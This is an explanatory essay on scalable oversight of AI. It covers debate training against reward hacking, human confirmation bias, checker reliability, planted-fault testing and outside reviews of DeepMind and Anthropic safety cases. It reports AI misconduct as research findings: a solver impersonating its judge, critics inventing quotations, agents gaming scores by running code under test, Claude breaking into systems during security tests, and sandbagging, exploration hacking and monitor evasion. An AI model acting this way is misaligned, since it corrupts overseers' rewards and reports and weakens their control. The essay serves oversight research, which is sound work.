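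At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge decides the rewards.) The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. Each round worked like this:

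1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, now acting as the critic, writes a short criticism of it.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement. In the comparison condition, the judge saw the solution without a critique.

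Without a critic, the solver learned to hack the judge by adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers did this. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's rewards kept going up while its real accuracy peaked and then fell.

With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. At its best, the solver got 74.7% of unfamiliar problems right, compared with 72.6% without a critic. A version trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. By the recovered-share formula for weak-to-strong generalisation, adding the critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or about 45%.

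The lack of a collapse matters more than the two extra points, because on a task with no answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training. But the comparison is imperfect. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore changed more slowly, and it may have behaved well partly because it had less opportunity to learn the tricks.

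The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers add restrictions of this kind.

Even with a limit, the critic did not become honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward came from getting solutions rejected. By the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct and often objected to trivial ambiguities in the question. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Adding a third turn, in which the solver could reply, then made the judge more reliable.

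The same training pressure can also help developers. When the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and the solver ended up about as accurate as usual. But an instruction is a mild form of misalignment, and a goal the model had learned in training might be harder to remove.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to denounce every solution in strong language, whether or not anything was wrong with it. In the longer version of the debate, it first wrote that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected correct solutions more and more often.

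Surprisingly, the solver's accuracy kept rising. This can happen because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. A judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones performs poorly, but correct solutions still score above average, so training reinforces them. The published curves come from a single run per version, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

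Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould and colleagues (2026) had a model write up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming problems and kept the one that did best with the judge. When the judge worked alone, this selection made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed the problem, and selecting for a more persuasive critic gave no significant further benefit. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. The results may differ because a solver in training keeps finding new ways to fool the judge, which a critic that never changes can't catch.

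Both training experiments used mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Nobody has yet shown that debate training prevents reward hacking on tasks such as writing a policy report or a research plan, where it is most needed.

### How people use an AI's answer

In the debate experiments with people, the judge didn't know which answer the AI system would give on its own. In practice a supervisor often will know, because they are checking that answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people in this position in *Confirmation Bias*. They told participants that an AI system was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions, which were about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

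In the first experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with the AI system. They ended up 71% accurate, slightly worse than if they had accepted all of its answers. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both sides, as in a one-round debate. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions where the AI system was wrong.

The second experiment gave people a much better chance. The researchers paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. Those with the list were 73% accurate, and those without it were 74% accurate. A separate group of ten people who never saw an AI answer was 73% accurate.

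The 106 people had a total of around 1,700 hours for research and did no better than someone who did no research and agreed with everything. The research also made them more confident in the AI system's answers, including the wrong ones. This is **confirmation bias**, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what you already think. Someone who checks six claims in a wrong answer may find that five are true and trust the answer more. Some participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this didn't prevent the bias.

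Recchia and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation for a well-known 2022 result, in which people working with a language model beat both the model alone and people alone. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. If someone knows 20% of the answers and the model is right on three-quarters of the others, that person can score 80% without evaluating any of the model's answers. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the same person would add only 0.2 percentage points to the model's score.

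These tests used simple forms of help and models from 2023, and the researchers say their results show little about scalable oversight in general. But they set a standard that debate has rarely had to meet. Carro and colleagues' consultant had to defend false statements half the time, so their experiment doesn't show that reading a debate is better than believing Claude Opus 4.5's own answer. Believing the model might well be better for someone who only wants correct answers, but it doesn't help someone find out whether the model is trustworthy.

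### As the gap grows

The overseers in these experiments were only moderately weaker than the systems they judged. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what happens when the gap is larger. They had models of different strengths play four games in which a system tries to get past an overseer. They measured the gap in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

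They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps check one stronger still. With a total gap of 400 points, the chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding hidden liars), 10.0% for spotting a backdoor in code, and 9.4% for a game about stopping an AI system from escaping control. All four figures fall as the overseen system gets stronger.

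Debate did best because stronger judges won more often, while stronger debaters were not much better at fooling them. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. The figures are best used to compare the games. Even so, an overseer that catches a backdoor one time in ten is far too unreliable to serve as a safeguard.

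Unlike debate, weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't require anyone to judge the strong model's answers. In OpenAI's original 2023 experiments, GPT-4 learned from labels produced by a model about the size of GPT-2, and performed roughly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. That is far better than its supervisor but well below what GPT-4 could do.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave this research problem to AI agents in an experiment called *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two people first spent a week adjusting known methods on two small open models and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a properly trained strong model. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

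The agents' best method carried over well to new mathematics problems and less well to code. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it produced no significant improvement. Some agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem, such as running the code under test to get the right answers. Calculating the score required correct labels, so using agents to search for methods is promising mainly on tasks people can already grade.

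### What companies use

OpenAI has an AI system that reviews every proposed change to its internal code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes how the system is trained to read a change, explore the surrounding code and run tests before it comments. Programmers changed their code in response to about half of its comments. In late 2025, it also reviewed more than 100,000 changes a day from outside customers.

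OpenAI deliberately made the reviewer cautious about raising alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that is often wrong. How cautious it should be depends on what a missed bug would cost. Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to read, a false alarm wastes another 20, and catching a real bug saves an hour. If p is the chance that the comment is right, it is worth making when

60p > 5 + 20(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 31%. If the bug would cost 100 hours of work, the comment is worth making when p is above 0.4%. So a reviewer tuned for ordinary software will keep quiet about many suspicions that somebody responsible for a power station would want to hear.

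This seems to conflict with Bodkin and colleagues, who wrote in October 2026 that no frontier laboratory had documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as scalable oversight. An AI reviewer that lists problems for a person to consider is a form of critique, and it follows almost exactly the arrangement that Elasky and colleagues recommend, with one answer, one criticism and one judge. If such reviewers count, scalable oversight is already in use on a very large scale. But the reviewer isn't a weaker system overseeing a stronger one, and it has no opponent. Bodkin and colleagues' statement still appears to be right for debate, recursive reward modelling and weak-to-strong training. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of safety methods for agents, considers it too early even to rank debate against its alternatives for agents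 in production.

OpenAI's figures also measure usefulness more than safety. If programmers act on half of the comments, the comments are probably worth reading, but we still don't know how many bugs the reviewer didn't mention. The company could estimate that number by planting known bugs. Bugs that a capable model had hidden on purpose would be a harder test, and the 10% success rate for backdoors suggests that the reviewer might do much worse on it.

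## Who checks the automated checkers?

Interpretability and scalable oversight both use AI to check AI. Language models label features, describe activations, criticise answers and judge debates. People who rely on this work have to trust the checkers instead of the model under examination, and most of the checkers are neural networks that nobody has verified either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers from the company's own models, includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment.

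Suppose a shop's customer-service model handles 10,000 conversations a day, and the shop uses a second model to look for improper refunds. The shop could use a third model to check the second, but then it would need a reason to trust the third. The chain has to end at something people trust for a reason other than another model's approval. With a computer-checked proof, the chain ends at the kernel, a small program that checks the proof and that experts can examine line by line. Language models have only partial substitutes for such a kernel.

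### Reasons to trust a checker

One option is to use a checker that is weaker than the model it checks. A small or old model is less likely to be capable of elaborate deception, and people have had longer to study it. But a weak checker may not be able to understand the stronger model's work. In the debate experiments, a maths solver learned to fool its weaker judge.

A checker can also point people to evidence they can confirm themselves. In the tax ledger, the challenger names a row and the judge opens the receipt. When a natural language autoencoder led researchers to suspect that some training examples were badly translated, they searched the data and found them. In these cases, the evidence is good whether or not the checker is honest.

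This works for the conversations that the shop's second model flags, but not for the ones it doesn't. If it flags 30, an employee can read them all in an hour, at two minutes each. Reading the other 9,970 would take 332 hours, and no single thing in them shows that they are all fine.

### Planting faults

People can estimate how many faults a checker misses by planting some and counting how many it catches. Suppose the shop adds 60 fake improper refunds to the day's conversations, and the second model catches 54 of them, along with 45 real ones. It seems to miss about 10%, so there were probably about 50 real ones, of which it missed five. With only 60 planted faults, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%, so the model could have missed between two and eleven real ones.

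Showing that the model is highly reliable takes many more planted faults. If it catches all 60, the shop can conclude from the rule of three only that it misses fewer than about 5% of faults. To show that it misses fewer than 0.1%, the shop would have to plant 3,000 faults, and the model would have to catch them all.

The estimate also assumes that real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, but an employee who invents fake refunds will probably think of the obvious kinds.

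People can test a checker more rigorously by trying to beat it. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled monitors. METR still concluded that doing this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. This argument is reasonable, but it applies only to models that have to write down their plans.

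A checker can also fail because nobody gives it the right material. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the missing set only while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

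Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 770 work-years. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful test, much like catching planted faults, but four is a small sample. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since they all came from tests that the same outside partner built. And the reviewer was Claude, so if Claude tends to regard some kind of break-in as acceptable, it might not have flagged that kind in the transcripts.

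Sometimes a checker has a gap for months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's assessment, mentions an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier, in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. Planting a few forbidden requests every week is an easy way to look for such gaps, if the requests take the same route as real ones.

### When two checks miss the same faults

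If one checker isn't reliable enough, a company can add another. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both.

Now suppose that 5% of faults, or 50 out of 1,000, are invisible to both checkers. Each checker misses 100 faults in total, so it misses 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3%. If these remaining misses are independent, about 2.6 of the 950 get past both checkers. Adding the 50 invisible faults gives about 52.6 out of 1,000, or 5.3%.

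| Checkers | Faults that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| One that misses 10% | 10% |
| Two, with independent misses | 1% |
| Two, with 5% of faults invisible to both | 5.3% |
| Three, with the same 5% invisible to all | 5.01% |
| Two with the shared blind spot, plus an unrelated one that misses 40% | 2.1% |

A third checker that misses the same faults as the first two catches almost nothing new. A much worse checker, which misses 40% of faults, still catches more than half of the remaining ones because it misses different faults.

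Two copies of the same model will probably share many blind spots, since they learned from the same data. Using models from two companies should help, but both may have trained on much of the same public text, including any poisoned documents in it. Combining different kinds of evidence is usually better. The shop could have one checker read the conversations and a simple program compare every refund with the stock records. The program can't detect whether a customer was lying, but a persuasive message won't change its result.

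People can plant faults and count how many both checkers miss. If each checker misses about 100 out of 1,000, both would miss about 10 of the same faults when their misses are independent, and about 53 when they share the blind spot in the example. But people may not think to plant the kinds of fault that neither checker can detect.

### What a safety case is

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for dangerous equipment. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this heater will not start a fire in a house with standard wiring", and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that somebody can examine.

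For AI, the evidence might include test results, interpretability findings and reports from automated monitors. The format shows which of these the conclusion depends on, though it doesn't make any of them more reliable. A reader can then look for a **defeater**, a reason to doubt a particular step. For instance, if the tests and the monitors both depend on the model not recognising a test, a reason to doubt that assumption affects both.

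Developers usually write their own safety cases, and they have a financial interest in the answer. That is why outside reviews matter.

### Six outsiders review a DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by **scheming**, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want. The argument has two halves:

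1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

This structure is clever because DeepMind doesn't have to show that the model's goals are good. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) call the argument unusually explicit and praise DeepMind for releasing its tests. They also found serious gaps in both halves of the argument.

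Six people did the review, working about a day a week for three months. They relied mainly on public documents, including the safety case, DeepMind's general safety framework and the model card. DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers had no other contact with the company.

Some of the gaps made it unclear what the reviewers were assessing. The safety case applies to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The paper also doesn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as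 research.

In the first half of its argument, DeepMind assumes that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers cite two accidents in response. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

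The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, but they still count against the assumption. If a careless employee can get a disastrous change past ordinary controls, a malicious one could submit the same change, perhaps without much stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

For the second half, Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without expert stealth skills fails a stealth test 95% of the time, and a model that has them and tries its best fails 19% of the time. A failure is then five times as likely from the model without the skills, which is fairly good evidence that the tested model lacks them. But a stealthy model that fails on purpose might also fail 95% of the time, and then a failure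 is no evidence. Failing on purpose is called **sandbagging**, and DeepMind had not ruled it out.

Those percentages are invented. The reviewers chose not to publish their own because the numbers would have been too subjective. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model does badly on DeepMind's stealth tests, but only weak evidence that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They also thought the stealth tests were less independent of each other than their number suggests.

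Their challenge to human oversight applies well beyond this model. AI systems work faster than employees, produce more than people can review and tend to make the same mistakes as one another, which weakens DeepMind's comparison of an AI system to an employee whose colleagues check the work. A thousand copies of one model may all have the same fault, and together they could do more damage than one bad employee in a thousand. The checkers can also be tired, rushed, used to false alarms or too ready to believe the system, and the safety case doesn't specify how they would check the work.

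The reviewers also say that if employees come to rely on a model to help maintain safety systems, those systems may weaken without anyone intending it, and a later model could exploit the weakness. The regress can therefore continue from one model to the next, so a developer has to ask which models helped build a checker as well as which model it monitors.

The reviewers set out to show that the system wasn't safe, which helps counter a developer's optimism but makes a favourable verdict unlikely. They held the safety case to the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they accept that its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. But their main objections don't depend on those standards. Under any standard, a reader needs to know what "severe harm" means before judging whether anyone has shown that it won't happen.

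### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 report makes a broader argument about misalignment that doesn't rest only on what its models can't do. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

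The second of those claims rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic says each of these makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". This reasoning is fair if the four kinds of evidence can fail separately, but they may fail together. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and it looked partly with the same kinds of tests. The report lists evaluation awareness among the reasons it could be wrong.

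In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their only evidence was the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

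Reviewers who have only a company's report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, but not whether the company ran the tests properly or left out an awkward result. METR had more access when it reviewed other Anthropic assessments, and those reviews show what reviewers can find with it.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed an assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. METR had an unredacted copy and other internal materials. It disagreed with the assessment mainly about how well the alignment tests would detect misalignment, since the model might have recognised them as tests.

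Two months later, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that the same model posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR found too small and too coarse to show much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. Based on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

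In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it. The first results came in November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

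| Subject of the review | What the reviewers could see | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, scheming (April 2026) | Mainly public documents | Important gaps in the argument and evidence |
| Anthropic, automated research (May 2026) | The report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence inadequate |
| Anthropic, misalignment (October 2026) | The internal report only | Risk low, but doubts about the methodology |
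| Anthropic, automated research (November 2026) | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

Giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, explains that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment. That is probably better than trusting Anthropic's alone, but it adds another checker whose work they can't fully examine.

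### What a safety case based on debate would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes a future scenario in which an AI company uses a system slightly more capable than people for research and worries that it might sabotage the work, for instance by inventing results. One copy of the system answers questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset.

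The company would have to defend four claims: that training has taught the system to play debate about as well as it can, that a system this good at debate makes mistakes in only a small share of cases, that continued training keeps that share small after release, and that mistakes at that rate can't cause a disaster.

The last claim limits where the argument applies. If one bad decision costs at most $2,000 and the developers can correct the system after every 500 decisions, they lose at most $1 million between corrections, even if every decision is bad. A single bad command to a power station could cost far more than that before anyone could retrain the system.

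Debate rests on premises that are still unsettled. One is that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments, which contain flaws that neither side can find. Prover-estimator debate handles these arguments only when they are stable. Another premise is that the human judgments debate relies on are good enough, which a shared bias would undermine.

The third is that the model doesn't hold back in training. Training can reinforce only what a model tries. If a debater never uses a devastating counterargument, training can't reward it, and the debaters may seem to have reached their best play when they haven't. This is **exploration hacking**, and nobody knows how to rule it out reliably. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues strongly expect that doing so will take new white-box techniques. If they are right, debate can't replace interpretability in an argument of this kind, because it needs interpretability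 to show that the training worked.

They don't think anyone could make a strong case from the sketch today. For now, it is useful because it turns a vague hope that debate will keep AI honest into separate problems that researchers can work on.

### When the law requires a person

Lawmakers can require that a person oversee an AI system, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for some systems. But this oversight may reassure people without making the system much safer.

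Suppose an office employee has to approve 600 AI decisions a day, which gives her 48 seconds for each. The system gets 2% of them wrong, or 12 a day. An automated check used to catch half of these mistakes, so six got through, but the office dropped the check because a person now reviews everything. If she catches a quarter of the mistakes, nine get through. That is three more than before, although the office can truthfully report that a human approved every decision.

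*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a long-standing version of the same problem in American law, where courts have to oversee expert agencies whose work they often can't follow. The Supreme Court justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In response, the law required agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information. According to Caputo, these requirements increasingly replaced checks on whether a decision was right. One recent revision of an air-pollution standard took three years and a 200-page preamble to change a single number.

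Caputo hopes AI can help courts test the substance of an agency's reasoning instead of confirming that a paper trail exists. He proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their own AI tools to a set standard. This could work well where auditors can compare a tool's answers with known correct ones. Elsewhere, the court would still need a reason to trust the audit.

A legal duty is more useful if it covers what reviewers can actually do. The law could require the office to show three things an inspector can measure: how many planted mistakes its reviewers catch, how long they have for each decision, and whether they can stop the system.

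### What people still have to do

People have to choose the specification. DeepMind has sensibly written that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. Society hasn't written down a definition, so Barrett and colleagues had to pick one. An AI system can propose definitions and point out their gaps, but if it also decides which harms matter, nobody has an outside standard for judging its decisions.

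They also have to decide how many mistakes to accept and which cases a person should see. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patients' records, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and clinicians could review the cases it seemed most likely to have got wrong. Without this review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To meet a reliability target of 76%, clinicians had to review 392 of every 1,000 cases with GPT-5.4 but only 296 with Sonnet 5.

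This is probably because Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong. A hospital that compared only the agents' accuracy would have missed a difference of almost 100 reviews per 1,000 cases. It would still have to decide whether 76% is good enough. It might be for a study of old records, but few people would accept it for choosing a patient's treatment.

People should help plant the faults used to test a checker, because a model that writes the tests may leave out the same faults that a similar model would miss. AI can cheaply produce thousands of variations, but people should add cases from real incidents and ask outsiders to try to get faults past the checker. People also need to keep the planted faults out of the checker's training data, or it may learn to recognise those examples.

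Someone then has to review a sample of the checker's work, including cases it passed. Reading 300 randomly chosen conversations that the second model approved would take a shop employee ten hours, at two minutes each. If she finds no improper refunds, the rate among approved conversations is probably below 1%. She should judge each conversation before seeing the model's explanation, so that the explanation doesn't bias her.

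Finally, somebody has to decide whether to release the system. The evidence rarely settles this, because a model can pose a low risk and still have crossed a line that its developer set as a warning, as METR's November review illustrates. Barrett and colleagues worry that companies will treat a safety case as paperwork, and recommend that reviewers look for signs that the people in charge understand the risks. They also suggest asking the developer which parts of its argument are weakest, ideally after the reviewers have made their own list. An executive should be able to answer that question before approving the release.
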